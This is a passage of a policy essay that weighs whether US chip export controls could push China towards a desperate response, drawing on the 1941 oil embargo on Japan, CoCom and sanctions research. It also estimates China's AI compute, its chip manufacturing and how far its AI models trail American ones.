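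Japan's response also depended on what the United States demanded. Japan could have regained its oil supply by withdrawing from China, but its army would not consider it. The United States has set no comparable condition for lifting its chip controls on China. Chinese leaders therefore don't have to back down publicly, but they also have no concession to offer that would reliably end the controls.

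### The fear of blockade

The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the threat of embargo had been pushing Germany and Japan towards conquest for years before 1941. The Allied blockade in the First World War killed 300,000 to 400,000 civilians in the Central Powers, and blockade famines killed another 500,000 people in the Middle East, according to figures that Mulder's friend Tooze repeats in a newsletter essay on the book, also titled *The Economic Weapon*. The League of Nations then made economic isolation its main means of stopping aggressors. This worked against small states. In 1921, for instance, the threat of sanctions dissuaded Yugoslavia from invading Albania.

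Larger states that wanted to redraw borders prepared to withstand a blockade instead. The League imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, and in 1936 Germany launched its Four Year Plan for rearmament and self-sufficiency. Mulder does not think the timing was a coincidence. But Germany, Italy and Japan all lacked enough raw materials at home, so safety from blockade seemed to require conquest, and each step towards conquest brought more economic pressure. Hitler reportedly told a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again. The economist Elizabeth Schumpeter, who had studied Japanese industry, warned in advance that Western sanctions would force Japan to take what it needed.

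*Book Forum* (Schaefer, Coates and colleagues, 2022) praises Mulder's book but finds gaps in it. Liane Hewitt points out that the historian Henry Cord Meyer had already made Mulder's argument about Germany in 1955, and that business leaders hardly appear in the book. Mulder replied that older German visions of a self-sufficient bloc differed a good deal from what officials did in the 1930s, and that company records are scattered across hundreds of archives. Benjamin Coates questions Mulder's claim that sanctions failed because they were too strong to use easily. He thinks it comes close to the familiar excuse that sanctions would work if governments tried them fully. Rhode, in *Book Review*, finds Mulder too optimistic about food supplies in wartime Germany and its allies.

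A more serious problem for the thesis is that these governments had other reasons to pursue self-sufficiency and conquest. The National Interest's *In War, the Economic Weapon Is No Silver Bullet* describes Japanese officers and officials who already had a plan for self-sufficiency. After ultranationalist officers assassinated Takahashi in 1936, the Finance Ministry could no longer hold down military spending, and in 1937 a skirmish near Beijing set off the war in China. Hitler wanted land in the east for racial reasons that had little to do with the League. Mulder's evidence is strongest on stockpiles, synthetic materials and industrial plans, which governments openly adopted as protection against sanctions. It is weaker on conquest, because fear of blockade gave Germany and Japan another reason to take territory that many of their leaders already wanted.

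### Forty years of CoCom

From 1950 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was not based on a treaty. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, which came to include computers, machine tools and chipmaking equipment.

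The Soviet Union responded mainly by copying and stealing Western technology. In the late 1960s its government decided to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360, which had been announced in 1964. The first ones appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet factories also copied American chips. The KGB had a department that collected Western technology from lists of what Soviet industry wanted. One of its officers, Vladimir Vetrov, passed thousands of its documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the embargo by supplying the Soviet Union with milling machines and controllers suited to making quieter submarine propellers.

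Soviet computing stayed years behind the West, but historians disagree about how much CoCom contributed to the lag. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) attributes much of it to the Soviet decision to copy existing designs. Chips improved so fast that a design was out of date by the time a factory had learned to reproduce it. Soviet industry also struggled with quality and had no large consumer market to pay for improvements. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) finds that CoCom held together best when it concentrated on goods of military value, because the European allies would not support a broader campaign to weaken the Soviet economy.

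No Soviet leader went to war to escape CoCom's controls. The Korean War began about six months after CoCom started work, but it arose from the division of Korea. CoCom took away little that the Soviet Union already had, because the country had plenty of oil and had never relied on Western computers. The rules also changed slowly enough for Soviet planners to expect them to continue. China resembles Japan more than the Soviet Union in how much it had to lose in October 2022, because its internet companies had built their data centres around American chips.

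China has also been embargoed. CoCom's members restricted exports to it more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union for much of the 1950s, and the United States kept up a nearly complete trade embargo until 1971. China was poor and isolated, but these restrictions did not stop a weapons programme that its leaders prioritised. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, after early help from Soviet engineers.

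### The supercomputer ban of 2015

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to four Chinese supercomputing institutions because it believed their machines served nuclear weapons research. The decision stopped Intel from supplying new processors for Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese-designed processors and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard ranking test. Tianhe-2's engineers later upgraded it with their own accelerator chips.

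The ban strengthened the case for a Chinese state programme that was already well under way. The programme, which developed the Sunway processors, had begun in the 2000s and had produced a working supercomputer by 2011. The sixteen months after the ban were too short to create a Chinese competitor to Intel from scratch, because that would have meant designing a new processor and building a supercomputer around it.

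TaihuLight was also less useful than its ranking suggested. Its memory was slow for its processing power, and it did worse than Tianhe-2 on a test closer to everyday scientific work. State laboratories could rewrite their programs for an unusual chip, but that is much harder for thousands of companies whose software is written for Nvidia hardware. China had also replaced foreign chip design more than the rest of the supply chain. When Washington restricted more Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers in 2021, TSMC reportedly stopped taking orders from one of the designers, Phytium. China responded to the two rounds of restrictions with more domestic development and more secrecy, and stopped entering its newest machines in the public ranking.

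### How often sanctions precede war

A list of embargoes drawn from memory will include too many that ended in war, because those are better known. Far more people have heard of Pearl Harbor than of TaihuLight, for example. Such a list therefore cannot show how often embargoes end in war. Better statistics would start from every case of sanctions, including the uneventful ones.

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, find that the use of military force becomes significantly more likely after a state imposes sanctions, especially if that state is a democracy. They suggest that democratic leaders find it hard to back down after committing themselves in public, but also face pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own voters little and so show little resolve. *Sanctioning violence*, which covers pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, finds that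 sanctioned states are also more likely to become targets of military action by countries that had no part in the sanctions.

These results are weaker evidence for desperate responses than they first appear. *Sanctioning violence* describes the earlier research as showing that states imposing sanctions are more likely to use force against their targets. In a desperate response, the target uses force against the state that sanctioned it, so the figures could be the same even if no case resembled Japan's.

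Hostility between states can also explain both the sanctions and the fighting. Suppose that hostile pairs of states have a 10% chance of fighting in a given decade and friendly pairs a 1% chance, and that governments sanction only hostile rivals. Sanctioned pairs would then fight more often than other pairs even if sanctions had no effect. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that governments are more willing to sanction a rival when they expect frequent conflict with it. The record of sanctions also omits successful threats, because a state that gives in to a threat is never sanctioned. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call the challenge posed by such selection problems "insurmountable".

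Some theoretical work suggests that sanctions can prevent wars. In McCormack and Pascoe's model in *Sanctions and Preventive War* (2017), sanctions can slow a shift in power that would otherwise lead the declining state to attack. This supports the argument that export controls give Washington an alternative to preventive war. But according to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, only moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or overly destructive ones can raise it.

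Timing also matters, according to *Can sanctions deter wars* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026), a study of Russia and Ukraine. In its model, two governments bargain over a dispute, and each knows its own cost of war better than the other does. The chance of peace is (K/η)², up to a maximum of 1, where K is the two countries' combined economic cost of war and η is a constant that reflects this uncertainty. Mayer and his colleagues set η so that peace was certain in 1995, shortly after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders. If K fell 3% below the lowest level at which peace is certain, the chance of war would rise from zero to about 6%.

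After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. By the model's estimate, this cut Ukraine's losses in a future war by nearly two percentage points of consumption but raised the chance of war by more than five points, because Ukraine had less reason to make concessions. By contrast, a credible threat in 2021 to impose the sanctions of 2024 if Russia invaded could have deterred the invasion. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption about 1995, and the model treats war as a failure of bargaining over economic costs, which leaves out much of what Vladimir Putin said he wanted. Still, the logic applies to chips, because a government that has already cut off a rival's supply can no longer threaten to do so.

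### Chips are not burned

The biggest difference between oil and chips is that ships and factories use up oil, while chips keep working for years after deliveries stop. Fighting uses oil faster, so Japan's planners could estimate when their fleet would stop moving. By contrast, if 5% of a country's AI chips failed each year and it could not replace any, it would still have about 90% after two years.

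An embargoed country's computing power would fall much faster relative to its rivals' than in absolute terms. If a rival started with the same computing power and doubled it every year, the embargoed country would have about 23% as much as its rival after two years. Whether this would feel like Japan's oil shortage depends on what the country wants the computing power for. A country that wants AI to run its factories and hospitals can manage with a smaller share, but a government that expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage within two years faces a deadline much like Tojo's, even though its own chips still work.

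Oil and chips also differ in how easily a country can replace them. Japan rationed civilian oil use and tried to manufacture substitutes, but it never had enough, and its remaining option was to seize foreign oilfields. A country can learn to make better chips at home, slowly and at great expense, as China is trying to do. Chipmaking machines fall between the two because they need spare parts and maintenance from their suppliers. Cutting off that support would shrink production capacity a country already has, so it would resemble the oil embargo more closely than a ban on new chips does.

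Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect a different outcome from Japan's in 1941. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American forces would have to fear the destruction of their cities in the first days of a war. Japan's leaders did not face that risk, and they could imagine a limited war that ended in negotiation after a few quick victories. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a few months before CoCom began its work, so nuclear deterrence was in place for nearly all the decades of peace under those controls. CoCom is therefore a better guide than Japan to the risk of a deliberate major war, but not to the risk of theft, economic retaliation or covert sabotage, which nuclear weapons do much less to deter.

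## How China's leaders read the controls

To judge how Xi Jinping's government interprets the chip controls, outsiders have to rely on speeches, plans, newspaper articles and its conduct, because nobody outside Beijing has records of its meetings like those of Japan's 1941 conferences. Chinese leaders have said for years that the United States wants to hold their country down. It is much less clear whether they also think coming second in AI would be ruinous.

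### What makes a restriction look like a threat

Few trade restrictions frighten the countries they target. A chip rule is more frightening if the government imposing it says it wants to hold back the target country as a whole, if the rule affects carmakers and hospitals as well as weapons laboratories, if nobody can predict what it will cover next year, and if the target can do nothing to get it lifted.

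The chance of relief probably matters most. In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ZTE nearly collapsed. Within three months it got its suppliers back by agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine and replacing its board. Beijing has no comparable way to get the chip controls lifted, although a single company may get a licence.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

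Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the plainest American statement of purpose three weeks before the first controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he told a technology conference that the United States had long used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

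Freezing the limit on chip sales, instead of letting it rise as chips improve, makes the leader's advantage grow over time. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and is twice as fast as the last. If a rival may always buy chips two generations old, the leader's best chips will always be four times as fast as the rival's. If the leader instead freezes the limit where it stands, its best chips will be 8 times as fast after two years and 16 times as fast after four.

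Sullivan did not name China in that passage, and he put investment at home first among his priorities, so the speech could be read as a call for America to advance faster. But he also praised the chip restrictions on Russia, and said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and in time weaken their forces. A Chinese official who read the speech after 7 October had little reason to choose the more charitable reading. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China. Without one, Beijing cannot tell how far behind Washington wants it to stay.

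Trump's licences for the H200, a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, came close to restoring the sliding scale. Other American statements have been starker. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's promise to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". It also quotes David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, who said that neither country could risk the other gaining a decisive advantage. A Chinese strategist who agreed with Sacks would have to conclude that China cannot tolerate an American lead either. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington analyst Barath Harithas, says export controls and American industrial policy together aim to "push China back as far as possible" and to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI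 that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

Even American calls for restraint can look like containment from Beijing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI was outpacing its safeguards and proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called his appeal, and similar ones from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The newspaper added that a safety framework without China was "not quite global". Editorials like this are partly propaganda, but the complaint has some substance, because the United States would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together while the chip controls stayed in place.

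### From Xi's complaint to the November statements

On 6 March 2023, five months after the first controls, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression", according to state media cited by RTHK (2023). He had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023, *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*). The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned of potential conflict (BTPM, 2023, *China accuses U.S. of containment and warns of potential conflict*).

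In the speech, Xi described American policy as a single campaign against China. The reported passages describe pressure of every kind, so they do not show how much the chip controls contributed to that view. Xi also blamed this pressure for China's difficulties at home, a claim that would be politically useful to him whether or not he believed it.

The official response to the November 2026 rule was narrower: the Commerce and Foreign Ministries complained about the rule's breadth and a broken understanding. On 17 November the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The conditional threat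 suggests that the ministry still thought it could change American policy. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and objected to American interference in China's trade with other countries.

Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, also quoted two Chinese experts who explained the rule differently. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, saw a pattern of constant escalation in which Washington can relabel any normal commercial channel as a "security loophole". Chen Hong, who directs an institute at East China Normal University, thought the rule was hasty and blamed pressure from Congress and power struggles between departments. Ma's explanation would mean that no concession will stop the next restriction, while Chen's would mean that the controls are less hostile than they look but also harder to predict, and that a friendly president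 might reverse them.

Beijing has acted more as if Chen were right. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November, a rare honour, and urged him to keep disagreements from escalating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blame divisions in the administration for the latest curbs and regard Trump as their best option, NDTV reported. This hope cannot last long, since Trump has about two years left in office and Democrats in the Congress that meets in January want tighter controls. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can do.

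### Whether Beijing expects superintelligence

A government can think AI matters enormously without expecting superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and it can expect superintelligence without thinking that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. Only expecting American dominance comes close to the fear of ruin that can make even a very damaging gamble look reasonable.

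Chinese leaders think AI matters. It is the only frontier technology on which the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, has held two study sessions, according to United Daily News' *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*. At the first, in October 2018, Xi called AI a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. At the second, in April 2025, he told his colleagues to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software and emphasise applications. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* sums up his approach as treating AI "more like electricity than nuclear weapons".

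Official plans fit that description. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Jiemian News' *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026) reported that the Politburo was still promoting AI+ on 30 July 2026. A state that expected a superintelligent rival within two years might not spend its effort on getting AI into factories.

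Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in a Party theory journal, calls AI a new "production tool" and warns that mystical ideas about machine minds could cause strategic misjudgments. Yang admits that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips, but argues that outside pressure often stimulates innovation and that the blockade could push China off the Western path of piling up computing power and electricity. On this reading, the controls are a hardship with some benefits, and they do not give China a deadline to act. The government wants its citizens to believe this, but many Chinese specialists share Yang's doubts about the Western path. At least a dozen prominent researchers and officials have publicly questioned how well language models reason, according to The Economist, and Chinese experts generally expect AGI later than Americans do. The scholar Di Dongsheng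 expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, according to the introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy*.

Other specialists think this picture is out of date. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, argued that the Party regards AGI as attainable and necessary, and is pursuing it alongside wide adoption of AI. Part of its evidence is weak, because it cites Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty but has an interest in impressing investors. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* makes a better argument, based on official language. The term Beijing used in 2017 could safely be translated as "general-purpose AI", but the new Five-Year Plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so it now seems to mean AGI. Even so, Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come through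 robots that learn from the physical world, and fewer of them expect software to improve itself in a sudden, rapid burst. People who expect the slower route have less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough.

Chinese AI companies have become more ambitious. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews with specialists, cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that China's leaders now care about AI more than any other technology, but do not treat each advance as a step towards AGI.

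### What changed in 2026

Many of the best-known sceptical assessments predate the advances of 2026. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (September 2025) found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and that top leaders had not made it a national target.

A year later the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). NDTV's *Explained* reports that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* adds that he warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to impose technology controls and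 monopolise standards. Chen's article is unusually good evidence that a senior official sees an American lead as a present danger, but he was worried about hacking, subversion and dependence, which are much lesser threats than American world domination.

In November the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with people's and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong essay by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative an outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than policy. The warning also concerns AI that nobody controls, while the case for a desperate response from China depends on AI that Washington controls. A government that feared only loss of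 control would have reason to cooperate, and in Shenzhen the two presidents promised more cooperation on AI.

Military writers come closer to arguing that time to act is running out. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026), a commentary published in the Chinese military's newspaper on 25 November, Zhang Xicheng calls preparing for AI-driven war a compulsory question that officers must race to answer. He writes that anyone half a beat slow will hardly get another chance to overtake. But armies everywhere tell their officers to hurry, and the remedies Zhang proposes are new habits of command, connected data and realistic training. He does not mention chips or superintelligence.

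By early December 2026, there was good evidence that Chinese leaders worried more about American AI than they had a year earlier, but no public sign that they expected a permanent American victory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warned in 2025 that rapid progress in American laboratories, continued controls and heated rhetoric could change the leaders' minds. All three continued in 2026, so older assessments of their views now deserve less confidence.

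### Beliefs and behaviour

Public statements are poor evidence of private beliefs because a government may choose the same words for different reasons. Chinese leaders might keep talking about factories to avoid alarming Washington, even if they thought superintelligence would decide everything. They might also think superintelligence is hype and still complain loudly about the controls to get them lifted. Harithas, the CSIS analyst, expects China to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses, perhaps by placing large clusters of chips at sites such as aluminium smelters, where their power use would not stand out. He infers this from what a Chinese planner would sensibly do and has no documents to confirm it.

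What Chinese leaders say about AI can reveal little about what they believe. In a hypothetical example, an analyst starts with a 30% estimate that they expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate. If leaders who believed this would stress everyday applications 70% of the time, and leaders who did not would do so 95% of the time, hearing them stress applications should lower the estimate only to about 24%.

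Choices that involve a sacrifice are stronger evidence, and Beijing's hesitation over the H200 is the best recent example. CSIS had projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, most of them weaker than an H200, so the 879,000 chips that Washington approved would have increased China's stock by almost a fifth and its computing power by a larger share. A government that expected AI to settle the rivalry within two years would have had a strong reason to take them. If a government with that expectation would hesitate 20% of the time, and one without it 60% of the time, the same analyst's estimate of the chance that Beijing holds it should fall from 30% to about 13%. Distrust of American supplies or a wish to protect Huawei could also explain the hesitation.

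Total spending on AI is harder to interpret, because the controls limit what China can buy. A better sign would be how it divides the chips it has. Giving most of them to one or two laboratories, and leaving fewer for banks, carmakers and shopping sites, would suggest that leaders expected a decisive contest. Internal military plans would also be better evidence than newspaper commentaries, especially if they treated American data centres as priority targets, though outsiders seldom see such documents. A crisis would be the best test, because leaders would have to show which risks they would take. Xi's warm welcome for Trump days after the November rule suggests patience, but not conclusively, because governments can negotiate while preparing to attack, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor.

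### Whether Beijing expected containment anyway

Chinese leaders arguably saw dependence on foreign technology as a security risk well before the controls. Xi said in March 2013 that China could safeguard its economic and military security only by holding core technology in its own hands, according to Nikkei Asia (2026). The work report to the Party congress of October 2022 was the first to have a section on national security, as China Leadership Monitor notes. Xi delivered the report nine days after the first chip rules, but the Party spends months drafting such reports, so the controls are very unlikely to have inspired it.

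China's state spending on chips also began well before 2022. Its main semiconductor investment fund, the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in a second round in 2019. The first round after the controls, in 2024, raised 344 billion. That is only about 15% more than the 300 billion or so it would have raised if it had grown by the same proportion as the second round. Two rounds make a very rough trend, the second followed American action against ZTE and Huawei, and the fund is only part of what China spends on chips. Still, the figures look more like continued growth under an existing policy than a sudden change in policy.

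Companies' behaviour suggests that the controls changed expectations about how soon restrictions would come and how widely they would apply. Until 2022, China's internet companies kept building data centres around American chips, and the government let them. Huawei, which Washington had restricted since 2019, was already replacing its American software and components. General suspicion of the United States was apparently not enough to make other companies pay for substitutes until the restrictions reached them too. By CSIS's count, Chinese companies acquired about 790,000 A800 and H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 rules, before the 2023 rules stopped the sales. Some of this was probably stockpiling, although the AI boom that followed ChatGPT would have increased demand anyway.

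## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Stockpiled chips helped Chinese companies through the early years of the controls. These companies still have far less computing power than their American rivals, but their best models are only about seven months behind. Supporters of the controls tend to cite the shortage of chips, while critics cite the quality of the models, so the two sides often don't address each other's evidence. The number of advanced chips China can make for itself determines how long the United States will have chips worth withholding.

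### How much computing power China has

Analysts estimate China's stock of AI chips by adding up the chips in sales reports, smuggling cases and known rentals. To compare fast chips with slow ones, they count in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The H100 calculates as fast as the H200 but has less memory. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the stock at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

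| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The count of legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Estimates of smuggling can change suddenly, as when news of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The figure for rented chips includes an allowance for undiscovered data centres.

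In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino started from the work that the chips do. He estimated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train and run its AI systems, assumed that a fifth of the country's chips are working at any moment, and also got 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share at work, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

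The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since published a higher estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. (CSIS also projected 4.6 million for the end of 2025, but it counted chips of every speed.) The institute attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Before the November rule on rented chips, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented.

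How far China trails the United States in computing power depends on the measure. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times China's number, though the American chips are faster. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the computing power China owns at less than 5% of America's. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, even with rented chips included.

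China's total chip supply may not matter much if it can concentrate the chips it has. Harithas, the CSIS analyst, argues that Beijing needs only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000 chips when he wrote. He expects this strategy to work for some years and then fail, because by 2030 one frontier model could need millions of chips.

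### Smuggled and rented chips

In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the text of a podcast episode, describes the trip and also mentions a ByteDance cluster in Norway and a deal between Tencent and the American company Oracle.

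Rented chips are more useful for training advanced models than their share of China's compute suggests, because many are from the latest generation and sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they provide about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Those laboratories could only have rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

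Enforcement has sometimes worked. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, 80,000 Hours reports. But Chinese companies also found substitutes. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just under the export limits, and used them for AI.

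There was also a case for leaving the rental market alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that doing so let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved business for American cloud providers and left Washington able to threaten restrictions later. The November rule imposes some of those restrictions, which leaves Washington with less to threaten.

Its first effects appeared within weeks. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later, according to Hindustan Times. Executives seldom volunteer such news to investors, so his statement is better evidence than most. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases too. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek have less to fall back on than the large companies, which have stockpiles.

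How long this lasts depends on enforcement. A Beijing-based consultant thinks middlemen could lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly because, a week after the rule came out, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang.

### What Chinese factories can make

China's own output of AI chips is a small fraction of America's. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. The US figure counts chips that American companies design, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. ServerNews reports that the research group Epoch AI puts Huawei's output this year at under 4% of Nvidia's.

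The totals for earlier years overstate how much Chinese factories produced. By ChinaTalk's count, China has acquired about 1.25 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. TSMC made many of the processors inside them for an intermediary, apparently without knowing where they would end up, until it stopped in 2024. At their advertised speed, the chips are equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, but it is unclear how close they come to that speed in real use.

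SMIC surprised many experts in 2022 by producing 7-nanometre chips with its older lithography machines, but has found it much harder to make them cheaply and in large numbers. CSIS describes a Huawei prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, with reported targets of 5-nanometre production in 2026 and volume manufacturing in 2027. Those dates look optimistic, because ASML took more than a decade to go from its first prototypes to volume production.

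Memory currently limits output even more than lithography does. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that the Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. One faulty layer ruins a stack, so if each of eight layers has an 82% chance of being sound, only about 20% of the stacks will work. Chinese-made memory went into only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest used stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. Huawei has nonetheless brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

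### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The lag between the two countries is the time a Chinese model takes to match a score first reached by an American one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 through 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

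A single model is a poor guide to how far Chinese AI trails American AI because its score is uncertain. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159. The model would have been eight months behind at the bottom of that range and level with the best American model of the same month at the top.

Other measurements differ partly because they measure different things. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with those that companies keep to themselves. Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, but the paper does not compare countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found it weaker than DeepSeek's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Stanford's 2026 AI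 Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That figure is a difference in scores and does not show how many months the gap would take to close.

How far behind Chinese models appear also depends on the task. In July 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them produced a site that worked perfectly. Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The task was too easy to show much difference in ability. In the same month Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US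 rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A government worried about cyberattacks would care far more about the hacking result.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot released with Kimi K3, the model beat Fable 5 on 12 and the somewhat older Opus 4.8 on 30, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

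Release dates probably make the gap look too small. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. The gap may also have grown since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months. It reports that the leading American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the leading Chinese model scored 47, though a recent change to the index's tests had lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

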